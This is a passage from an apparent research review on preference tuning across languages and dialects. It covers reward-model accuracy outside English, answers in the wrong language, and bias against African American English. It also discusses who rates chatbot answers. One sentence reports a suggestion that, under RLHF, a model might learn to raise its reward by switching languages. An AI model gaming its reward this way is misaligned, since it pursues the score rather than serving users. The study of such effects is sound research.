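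Translating the requests did not clearly help either. DPO with translated requests beat DPO with the English originals in four of six languages, but its average advantage came entirely from Italian, where the score rose 3.6 points with translated requests and fell 0.7 with the originals. Across the other five languages, the English originals did slightly better on average. For languages that a model knows well, English preference data may therefore be nearly as useful as translated data.

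Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM separately for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. On open-ended requests, an AI judge preferred the DPO version to the original in all four languages. This is encouraging for smaller languages, but no speakers of these languages assessed the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how reliably their reward model ranks answers in each language.

### How well reward models judge other languages

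A reward model trained on English can guide tuning in Welsh only if it can distinguish a good Welsh answer from a bad one. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, tested this ability in 23 languages. They used Google Translate to translate an English set of answer pairs, each with one answer known to be better, then had people check the translations and remove faulty items. A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

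All the scorers did worse in other languages than in English. Chat models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average, while dedicated reward models and DPO-tuned models used as scorers lost more than 8%. Some were close to guessing in some languages. Tülu 2 13B DPO picked the better answer 73.6% of the time in German, but only 59.4% in Hindi and 57.5% in Persian. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

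Tülu's losses also depended on the kind of request. It was 20 points less accurate than in English on ordinary chat, but 1 point more accurate on reasoning, where an answer is usually right or wrong. Some of the loss comes from the test's translations, since accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points when Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation program with Google Translate. Newer reward models do better. The one Zhang and colleagues used averaged 88.2% on the same benchmark.

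Most of these 23 languages have plenty of text online. Another benchmark, MM-Eval, covers 18 languages in its main part and 122 in an additional part, according to *mR3* (2025). In *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues collected 6,423 pairs with human judgments in 47 language varieties to measure whether answers have the quality of a native speaker's. Training AI judges on such data improved them substantially, though they still sometimes disagreed with people. Larger collections of human judgments tend to cover fewer places. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, has 233,319 comparisons from five countries.

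A reward model can rank answers well within each language and still score the same content higher in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight scorers rate the M-RewardBench pairs in all 23 languages and found higher scores for languages with less text online. AI judges using a five-point scale rated the same content up to half a point higher in Hindi or Hebrew than in Italian or French. For trained reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

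Accuracy tests can't detect this shift, and it doesn't affect DPO on pairs within one language, because both depend only on which of two answers to the same request scores higher. The shift matters when developers keep every answer that scores above a fixed cutoff. With the cutoff at the median, the share of answers kept differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that in RLHF a model might learn to raise its score by switching languages.

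It is unclear why less familiar languages score higher. Scores rose with the reward models' uncertainty about the text, but differences between languages remained after the researchers controlled for this uncertainty. Uneven translation quality may also have contributed. The researchers describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues, who produced them, report using Google Translate with human checks.

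### Wolof, Yoruba and other languages with little text

Work on languages that models handle very poorly usually combines several kinds of training, which makes the effect of preference tuning hard to isolate. About 23 million people speak Wolof, mostly in Senegal. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) could collect only 13 million tokens of plain Wolof text, too little for further pretraining. They used 446,000 instruction examples instead, made up of French–Wolof sentence pairs, datasets they translated into Wolof with Google Translate, and some English. Two native speakers rated 50 of the machine-translated sentences and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof.

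They then applied DPO with 233,804 preference pairs, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. They wanted to strengthen general assistant skills while keeping the Wolof that the models had already learned from instruction tuning. As a further safeguard, they averaged the parameters of the original, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models. DPO and averaging helped larger models more, and the finished 8- and 14-billion-parameter models competed with much larger commercial systems.

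In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) created preference data to train models that tutor learners of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lingala, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Yoruba and Zulu. They started with dictionary entries that native speakers had verified, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the preferred answers and much smaller models to write the rejected ones, producing about 31,000 pairs. Instruction tuning and DPO together raised an AI judge's scores by 1.8% to 15.5%. Native speakers checked samples of the data, but the labels are based on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better, so training can reward Gemini's mistakes in these languages.

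Research on South Asian languages also depends heavily on English data. *Relic* (2025) adapts three English preference datasets to build reward models for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, and also draws on better-resourced related or neighboring languages such as Hindi and Bengali. For Hindi, *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) combines English preference pairs with partly translated ones. Such data can teach a model to recognize a helpful answer in Santali, but the judgments still come from the people who rated the English versions.

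Another approach is to make better use of a few native examples. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a separate task and trains a model to adapt to a new language from little data. This substantially outperformed ordinary RLHF and DPO in low-resource settings, with models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters.

Arabic combines both problems because speakers grow up with a regional dialect, while most Arabic training text is in Modern Standard Arabic. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compares instruction tuning, DPO and related methods on Arabic preference data, but uses only the Modern Standard Arabic portion of its instruction dataset. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) tests five pretrained models for a preference between Cairo's dialect and the less prestigious Sa'idi dialect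 of southern Egypt. As a control, the researchers replaced dialect markers with a meaningless letter to check whether models treat dialect forms as typing errors. Because the models are pretrained, the study can't show what preference tuning changes.

When tuning lowers a model's performance, the loss can also be larger in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after alignment training, an 8-billion-parameter model lost more correctness and fluency in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In a 70-billion-parameter model, fluency mostly improved but correctness usually fell, again most in low-resource languages. Safety training also generally transfers less well to low-resource languages, a problem that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and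 Swahili.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model may understand a question in Korean but answer it in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) call this language confusion in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. It can affect a whole answer, some of its lines or single words. They distinguish it from code-switching, in which bilingual people naturally mix languages. They mainly measure the percentage of answers in which an automatic detector classifies every line as being in the user's language.

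Post-training can cause or correct this failure. In six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the Llama 2 70B base model passed the test 98.5% of the time, while the chat version passed only 6.0% of the time and never in Korean. Tuning raised the pass rate of Cohere's Command R from 85.9% to 99.6%.

Marchisio and colleagues then tuned the Command R base model themselves, one stage at a time. The table shows how often the model's answers to requests in a range of languages passed. The last column counts only answers that had passed the line test.

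| Training | Every line in the right language | No stray foreign words |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% |

English instruction tuning caused most of the increase in lines written in the wrong language, while English preference tuning did more to introduce stray words. Multilingual instruction tuning reduced the number of wrong-language lines, even though its data was still 90% English. Multilingual preference tuning barely reduced them further and made stray words slightly more common.

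The base model passed 99.0% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, so its failures did not come from an inability to use the languages. English preference tuning did help when a user asked in English for an answer in another language. It raised the pass rate from 78.3% to 85.7%, probably because the model had become better at following English instructions.

Developers can also use preference tuning to correct the habit directly, by pairing an answer in the right language with one in the wrong language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) did this with ORPO, a method that combines instruction and preference tuning in one step. Wrong-language output fell, with no significant loss on a Korean knowledge test. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes an easy way to make such pairs for a Hebrew model. The developers added an instruction to answer in Hebrew,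 collected the model's answer, and then deleted the instruction from the training pair, so that the model would learn to answer in Hebrew without being told to.

The mix of languages in the training data also affects which language a model answers in. *Fanar* (2025) reports that an imbalance in the DPO pairs made its Arabic and English model default to whichever language had more of them. *CC-Tuning* (2025) found that models often answered in the wrong language when trained with a method whose examples often pair a request in one language with an answer in another.

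Developers had largely fixed the problem for widely used languages by late 2024. Llama 3.1 70B passed the line test 99.0% of the time across 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3. But none of the 15 is as low-resource as Wolof or Yoruba. Models are weakest in such languages, so they should be most likely to fall back on English there.

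## What reward models learn to prefer

If a reward model is biased against a dialect, the chatbot tuned with it could pick up the bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). The models ranked answers slightly less accurately in AAE than in Standard American English (SAE). All 17 also scored SAE answers above answers machine-converted into AAE, even when the request was in AAE.

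In theory, preference tuning can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behavior. There is only limited evidence that this happens with dialect, and in a related test about countries, a chatbot barely adopted its reward model's bias.

### Three possible faults

A reward model could fail AAE speakers in three ways:

- **Ranking errors:** it confuses good and bad answers more often when the text is in AAE.
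- **A dialect penalty:** it gives an answer a lower score because the answer is in AAE.
- **A penalty for mirroring:** it scores an SAE reply above an AAE reply even when the user wrote in AAE.

Ranking errors do the clearest harm, because they can teach a chatbot to give AAE speakers false or unsafe answers. A dialect penalty affects anyone who asks for AAE text, such as a novelist writing dialogue. A penalty for mirroring harms AAE speakers only if they want a chatbot to answer in AAE, and many may not.

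### Ranking errors

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard collection of English requests, each paired with a better and a worse answer. They removed items containing code, because changing words in code can break it, and kept 1,843 items. They then converted the requests and both answers into AAE with the programs VALUE and PhonATe. The 17 scorers were 12 dedicated reward models and five language models tuned with DPO.

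All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). Average accuracy fell from about 78% in SAE to 74% in AAE, with losses ranging from 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. Even the most accurate model in SAE, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, dropped 4 points from 89%.

Some of the errors concern safety. One model ranked a refusal first when a user asked in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the request read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In another case, only the answers differed in dialect. InternLM2 preferred an answer that declined to interpret a blood test and recommended a doctor when the answers were in SAE, but one that eagerly offered to read the results when they were in AAE.

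The second example also shows a weakness of the test, because the conversion changed "upload" to "uploat." PhonATe's rule reflects a real feature of AAE pronunciation, but in writing the result looks like a typo. The test also assumes that the better answer is still better after conversion, which Mire and colleagues checked on only a limited sample.

Reward models may struggle with any rewording, not just with AAE. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items in ordinary English. The paraphrases lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the kind of task. Those losses are at least as large as the average 4-point drop in AAE, though the figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different models and different selections of items. Without a paraphrase control, it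 is unclear whether the drop in AAE is specific to the dialect or comes from a general weakness to rewording.

Even if the weakness is general, it would affect AAE speakers more, because they depart more often from SAE, the form that reward models handle best. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on samples from the public datasets behind the 17 models and found very little text resembling AAE. They suggest that this scarcity explains part of the drop. Testing this would require training the same reward model with and without AAE examples.

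*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) reports that reward models agree with the judgments of some groups more than others, across nine attributes that include age, gender and ethnicity. This disparity depends on whose opinions the training data contain, and it can occur even when everyone writes in SAE.

### Lower scores for AAE text

Mire and colleagues looked for a dialect penalty by comparing reward models' scores for matching SAE and AAE texts. Each model uses its own scale, so they report Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

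On the converted RewardBench answers, all 17 models scored SAE higher, with effects from 0.44 to 1.03. On 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets with SAE rewrites, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favor of SAE to 0.65 in favor of AAE. Four of the five DPO-tuned models were among the nine that favored AAE, including the three with the strongest preferences for it.

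Neither dataset fairly tests how reward models score AAE answers. The tweets are real writing but not answers to requests, so Mire and colleagues scored them as replies to an empty request. Reward models learn from requests and answers, so it is unclear what their scores mean without a request.

The converted answers have the right format but may not closely resemble AAE. By the dialect classifier's estimate, conversion raised the average AAE share of the preferred answers from 6% to only 10%, compared with 39% for the human-written AAE texts. The classifier was trained on tweets and relies on their vocabulary, so it probably understates the grammatical changes. Still, a reward model could be penalizing odd-looking text rather than AAE.

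Mire and colleagues also used the classifier to check whether scores fell as texts became more typical of AAE. On the human-written texts, scores fell for nine models and rose for the other eight. This comparison is weaker than the one between matched pairs because the tweets cover different subjects, and a reward model may score some subjects lower regardless of dialect.

Reward models' scores depend heavily on style in general. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a newer version of RewardBench. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Scores also depended on how closely an answer matched the writing style of particular language models. Chatbots rarely write in AAE, so an answer converted to AAE may lose points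 for not sounding like a chatbot. That would still put AAE at a disadvantage, but if this is the reason, informal SAE should lose points too.

### SAE replies to AAE requests

For the mirroring test, Mire and colleagues gave each reward model a request in AAE and compared its scores for an SAE reply and the same reply converted to AAE. All 17 models scored the SAE reply higher, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. When the request was in SAE, the effects also favored the SAE reply, ranging from 0.39 to 0.96.

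The user's dialect had little effect on the reward models' preferences. The average preference for the SAE reply was 0.62 when the user wrote in SAE and 0.57 when the user wrote in AAE. A reward model that had learned to reward mirroring would have preferred the AAE reply when the user wrote in AAE. These models seem to penalize AAE replies nearly equally in both cases, so the mirroring test mostly detects the dialect penalty again.

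The table shows the results for six of the 17 models. In the last three columns, a positive number means a higher score for SAE.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy in AAE, in points | Converted answers | Human-written texts | Replies to AAE requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | −4 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| InternLM2 20B | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2B baseline | −2 | 0.58 | −0.17 | 0.34 |
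| BTRM Qwen2 7B | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 | 0.45 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (DPO) | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.47 |

Reward models that lose more accuracy don't always prefer SAE replies more strongly. BTRM loses the most accuracy but has one of the weakest preferences for SAE replies, while Gemma loses little accuracy and still prefers them. Removing the dialect penalty would therefore not necessarily fix the ranking errors.

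### The same answer to two requests

Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found a much less consistent pattern. The main test used the corrected version of ReDial, whose AAE problems come from AAE speakers. Yang paired the SAE and AAE versions of each problem with the same correct answer, then subtracted one version's reward score from the other's. If dialect didn't affect the scores, the average difference would be zero.

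Five of the ten models scored the answer significantly higher after the SAE version of the problem, three scored it significantly higher after the AAE version, and two showed no significant difference. Averaged over the models, programming answers scored 0.43 points higher after the SAE version, while logic and planning answers scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher after the AAE version. The 0.04-point difference in mathematics was not significant. All these effects were small, with Cohen's *d* of at most 0.25.

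In a second test, Yang scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average (an effect size of 0.27) than tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For AAE alone, nine of the ten models scored the dialect tokens higher.

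Yang concludes that reward models don't penalize dialect words as such but may penalize dialect in context. The token test supports this only weakly, because the two sets of words differ in meaning as well as dialect. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a model could score it below "lil" for that reason alone. Still, the result makes it less likely that individual AAE words cause the penalty on converted answers.

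The two studies use different models, tasks and sources of AAE text, and any of these could contribute to their disagreement. The most important difference is what they compare. Mire and colleagues' mirroring test compares different answers to the same request. Yang's main test keeps the answer fixed and changes the request, a comparison that is very hard to interpret because of how reward models are usually trained.

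### Why scores for different requests are hard to compare

Bradley–Terry training depends only on the differences between scores for the same request, so it can't distinguish a reward model *r* from any other of the form

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*).

The constant *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer to the request *x*. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward models that differ only by *c*(*x*) as equivalent. They also prove that both lead to the same tuned chatbot, at least when training reaches its optimum.

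The hypothetical scores below show how this can mislead. The last column is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that a rater would choose the correct answer.

| Request | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In SAE | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| In AAE, model with a lower constant | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| In AAE, model with ranking problems | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 62% |

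In the second row, tuning would treat both users alike, because the correct answer outscores the wrong one by as much in AAE as in SAE. The correct answer does score a point lower in AAE, which looks like a bias against the dialect. In the third row, tuning would serve the AAE user worse, because the correct answer scores barely higher than the wrong one in AAE. This is easy to miss because the correct answer scores higher than it did in SAE, which looks like a bias toward AAE.

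Yang's main test uses only the scores for the correct answer, so it can't distinguish these cases. Arbitrary constants could produce a gap that changes direction from one subject to another. They could also explain the difference between two reward models that Yang compares, one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other on its instruction-tuned version. On average, the model built on the base version scored answers to SAE problems 0.41 points higher, while the other scored answers to AAE problems 0.19 points higher. Yang reads the reversal as a sign that dialect bias is unstable across training stages, but it may be unrelated to which answers either model prefers.

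Adding a wrong answer to each problem would largely solve this. Researchers could then compare how far the correct answer outscores the wrong one in SAE and in AAE, and the constants would cancel.

In practice, though, the constants appear to carry some information about quality. Developers sometimes use a reward model to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers across many requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied this use in *Poolwise* by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same request. This removes the constants but leaves the ranking within every request unchanged. When they then kept the top 30% of answers from the whole pool, the average human rating of those answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, for all six of their main reward models.

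If answers to AAE requests systematically score lower, such a filter would remove more of them, and later models would learn from even less AAE. A fixed cutoff could likewise remove more answers in the languages that reward models were found to score lower. It is uncertain how much this affects the final chatbot. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference between models tuned on data filtered with and without the subtraction.

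Developers can also constrain the constants during training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, so that scores from several reward models can be combined. Another option is to have raters compare answers to different requests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is possible in theory and can improve the data. Reward models trained on fixed-scale ratings instead of pairwise choices don't have free constants. With these models, a difference like the one Yang measured would be more informative, although it still wouldn't show a preference between two answers.

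The next table sorts the dialect tests by whether they keep the request the same.

| Test | Same request for both texts? | Source of the AAE text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, ranking accuracy | Yes | Conversion program | No paraphrase control |
| Mire and colleagues, converted answers | Not specified | Conversion program | Unnatural text |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written texts | Yes, but empty | Mostly tweets | Texts are not answers |
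| Mire and colleagues, replies to AAE requests | Yes | Conversion program | Unnatural text |
| Yang, same answer to two requests | No | AAE speakers | Free constants |
| Yang, single tokens | Yes | Tweets, ReDial and a conversion program | Words differ in meaning |

The mirroring test is the best evidence of a dialect penalty because it compares two versions of an answer to the same request. The SAE version won whichever dialect the request was in, which also makes up for the detail missing from the test of converted answers. None of the tests combines a real request with matching answers that people wrote in SAE and AAE, so the penalty is well established for machine-converted AAE but still uncertain for AAE as people write it.

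### How tuning amplifies a small preference

A short derivation shows why even a slight preference in the reward model can have a large effect. For a single request, with π₀ as the starting model, π as the model being tuned and β as the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀, the tuning objective is

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ).

Its optimum, with *Z* as the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is

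π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

To see why this is the optimum, solve it for the reward: *r*(*y*) = β ln( π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) + β ln *Z*. Putting that into the objective leaves

*J*(π) = β ln *Z* − β · KL( π ‖ π\* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible tuned model. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies *Z* and every e^(*r*/β) by the same factor, so π\* stays the same and the constants don't affect tuning.

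For an SAE reply S and an AAE reply A to the same request, *Z* cancels too:

π\*(S) / π\*(A) = [ π₀(S) / π₀(A) ] · e^( (*r*(S) − *r*(A)) / β ).

Tuning thus multiplies the odds of an SAE reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. For illustration, suppose the SAE reply scores 0.4 points higher and β is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the SAE reply about 60% of the time, only a slight preference. But tuning would multiply the odds of that reply by e^4, or about 55.

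The table shows the share of AAE replies that would remain after tuning with this 0.4-point difference, for a model that chooses between just two replies.

| AAE share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose a model answers in African American English (AAE) nine times out of ten before preference tuning. With β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, set at 0.1, tuning would make it answer mostly in Standard American English (SAE), even though four in ten raters preferred the AAE reply.

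The same multiplication applies to ranking errors. If a reward model scores a false answer to an AAE request 0.4 points above a true one, tuning with β at 0.1 multiplies the false answer's probability relative to the true one by about 55. Ranking errors are the more serious risk because they affect what AAE speakers learn from the chatbot.

Real reward models also score content, so an AAE reply that earned 0.4 points more for helpfulness would make up the difference. We also can't put Mire and colleagues' effect sizes into the formula, because Cohen's *d* measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores, and the formula uses the difference in reward points and the developers' β.

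A reward model's effect also depends on the language model it is used to train. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), SAE continuations were more predictable than AAE ones to all six language models tested, even when the preceding text was in AAE. When the models chose between the two continuations of an AAE text, most favored SAE. Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even. At least some of these models had already gone through post-training, so the test doesn't show which stage created the preference. But if an instruction-tuned model already favors SAE, a reward model that also favors SAE will push it further in that direction.

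The dialect penalty has little effect on a model that almost never writes AAE, and no effect if none of the answers it writes during RLHF are in AAE. In that case, RLHF would preserve a tendency to avoid AAE that pretraining or instruction tuning had already created.

### When the bias did not reach the chatbot

Ryan and colleagues found a strong bias in the reward model used to tune Starling, but it hardly showed up in the chatbot itself. They had also compared Starling's training stages on English dialects. To test the reward model, they collected 554 questions from Reddit that ask for an opinion about a country, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had it score 181 countries as answers to each. They ranked the countries by score for each question, reversing the order for negative questions, and then averaged the ranks. The free constants don't affect this test because each ranking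 compares answers to the same question.

The reward model placed the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For countries that also appear in Gallup polls of American adults, its ranking closely followed US opinion, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. It gave low scores to many countries in central Africa and the Middle East. Morocco came first overall, which did not match American opinion.

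Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by how predictable the corresponding answers were to each language model. Starling's ranking correlated poorly with its reward model's, but closely with those of Mistral, the base model, and OpenChat, the model that developers tuned to make Starling. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on a language model's preferences about subjects missing from the tuning data. If that data contains no requests for opinions about countries, the chatbot keeps the preferences it had before.

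This is consistent with the derivation, which describes the optimum only for the requests used in training. Behavior on other requests depends on how the changes generalize. But the result shows that biased reward model scores are not enough to establish that a chatbot is biased.

The test may also have missed part of the effect. A language model assigns higher probability to some country names simply because they are more common. According to the formula for π\*, the reward determines how much each answer's probability changes, not its final value. The two models' rankings could therefore be nearly identical even if Starling's probabilities had shifted slightly toward the answers with higher rewards. A more sensitive test would check whether the countries with the highest rewards became more likely answers between OpenChat and Starling.

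It is unclear whether dialect would behave like countries. AAE requests are probably rare in preference data too, so ranking errors that occur only on those requests may have little influence during tuning. A general penalty on AAE replies could matter more, because the reward model would also apply it when scoring replies to SAE requests, which are plentiful in tuning data. If the language model occasionally uses AAE features in its answers, tuning could discourage them everywhere, including in replies to AAE speakers.

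### Testing whether the bias reaches users

To settle this, researchers could tune copies of the same instruction-tuned model with different reward models and compare the results. In a similar experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, then used it to tune a language model. The tuned model's answers beat those of a model tuned with a conventional reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. This shows that making a reward model less sensitive to wording can improve a language model's answers, but Wu and colleagues did not test dialect.

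A dialect version would need three reward models trained on the same judgments. The first would be conventional. The second would learn to give similar scores to SAE and AAE versions of the same answer, using versions written by AAE speakers. The third would learn to do the same for SAE paraphrases, to separate the benefit of handling AAE from that of handling rewording in general. Each reward model would then tune its own copy of the language model, with the same requests, β and number of training steps.

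AAE speakers would write the test requests, ideally with parallel SAE versions. Researchers would test all three copies and the model before preference tuning, measuring whether the answers are correct, how AAE speakers rate them, and which dialect they are in. If the conventional reward model widened the gap in correctness and the AAE-trained one did not, ranking errors would be affecting users. If only the dialect of the replies changed, the penalty on AAE text would be affecting them instead. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a smaller β, which should increase any effect that comes from the reward model.

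## Whose judgments the models are trained on

Reward models learn from raters' judgments, and their bias against African American English (AAE) may well arise because few raters speak it. Outsiders can't check this. Developers published some facts about their raters between 2020 and 2022 and very little since, and the published figures don't cover dialect. AI models now also make many of the judgments, and they have their own dialect biases. Hiring raters who match the population would probably help less than one might expect, because standard training pools everyone's choices and a small group's preferences then have little effect on the result.

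### What developers have disclosed

The best-documented raters worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Ten identified as Southeast Asian, six as White and two as Black. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Only 17%, or about three people, were American, so few if any of the respondents could have grown up speaking AAE. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree.

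OpenAI selected applicants whose judgments matched those of its own researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on ranking answers and on flagging sensitive text. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying. Selecting for agreement limits how much raters' backgrounds can affect the judgments, because it screens out people who rank answers differently from the researchers.

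The rating form also asked whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Many people expect Standard American English (SAE) in customer service, so a rater could mark an AAE answer as inappropriate while following the instructions.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that the people who compared summaries were more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what five companies had published about their models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, reports that Anthropic's 2022 raters all lived in the United States and that 68% were White. The table summarizes what the review found about raters.

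| Developer | Early disclosures | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 40 contractors, with survey results | Nothing from GPT-4 onward |
| Anthropic | US-based raters, with demographics | Outside data-work companies, no demographics |
| Meta | Screening tests for Llama 2, no demographics | Nothing for Llama 3 or 4 |
| Google | Considers diversity for "certain" data work | Nothing further |
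| Alibaba | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta screened the people who wrote example answers with tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Chalkidis could not establish whether preference raters took the same tests. If they did, Meta chose raters partly for their attention to standard grammar.

Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work, mainly to countries in the Global South, but the companies don't acknowledge it in their own documents. A 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, notes that many preference judgments still come from a very small pool of people, some of whom work for the developer.

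### How much people's preferences differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is the most detailed public record of which people prefer which chatbot answers. The researchers paid 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries to talk with chatbots about subjects they chose, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and then continued with the model they had scored highest. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, because they wanted the participants' own views.

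The US and UK groups roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but the full sample skews White, Western and educated. The survey recorded ethnicity, birthplace and English proficiency but not dialect, so PRISM can't show what AAE speakers prefer.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, and a model may be better at the topics that one group prefers. But people disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

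Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a small group choosing one model for everyone. Groups of 100 white people chose models with a higher average rating across the whole US sample than representative groups of 100 did. But non-white participants were worse off with the white groups' choices. The overall average didn't show this loss because white participants made up most of the sample. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's first choice when it appeared with three others picked at random.

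Raters don't disagree like this about everything. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each everyday scenario. All the recorded demographic groups favored actions showing a particular personality trait at similar rates. PRISM steered many conversations toward values and controversy, where disagreement is most likely. Neither dataset shows whether groups agree about dialect.

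### Raters' attitudes toward AAE

The clearest evidence that raters' attitudes affect judgments of AAE comes from toxicity research, in which people label existing text as offensive or harmless. According to Mire and colleagues, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that both people and the detection programs trained on their labels are more likely to label AAE tweets "offensive" than other tweets.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links these labels to the raters' beliefs. In two online studies, people of varied backgrounds and political views rated posts that contained anti-Black language, AAE or vulgarity. Conservative raters and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Two raters could therefore follow the same instructions and produce opposite labels, so the behavior of a model trained on those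 labels would depend on which rater the developer hired.

Toxicity labels differ from preference judgments, however. A toxicity rater considers one property of a text that somebody wrote, while a preference rater chooses between two chatbot answers, mostly in SAE, and also weighs accuracy and usefulness. Someone who finds an AAE tweet offensive might still choose the more helpful answer to an AAE request.

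The toxicity findings apply most directly where preference raters judge harm. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to mark answers that contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected group. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness and mostly let raters decide what counted as harmful. A rater who finds AAE aggressive could penalize it in either setting, but neither company published a comparison of ratings by dialect.

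### When the rater is an AI model

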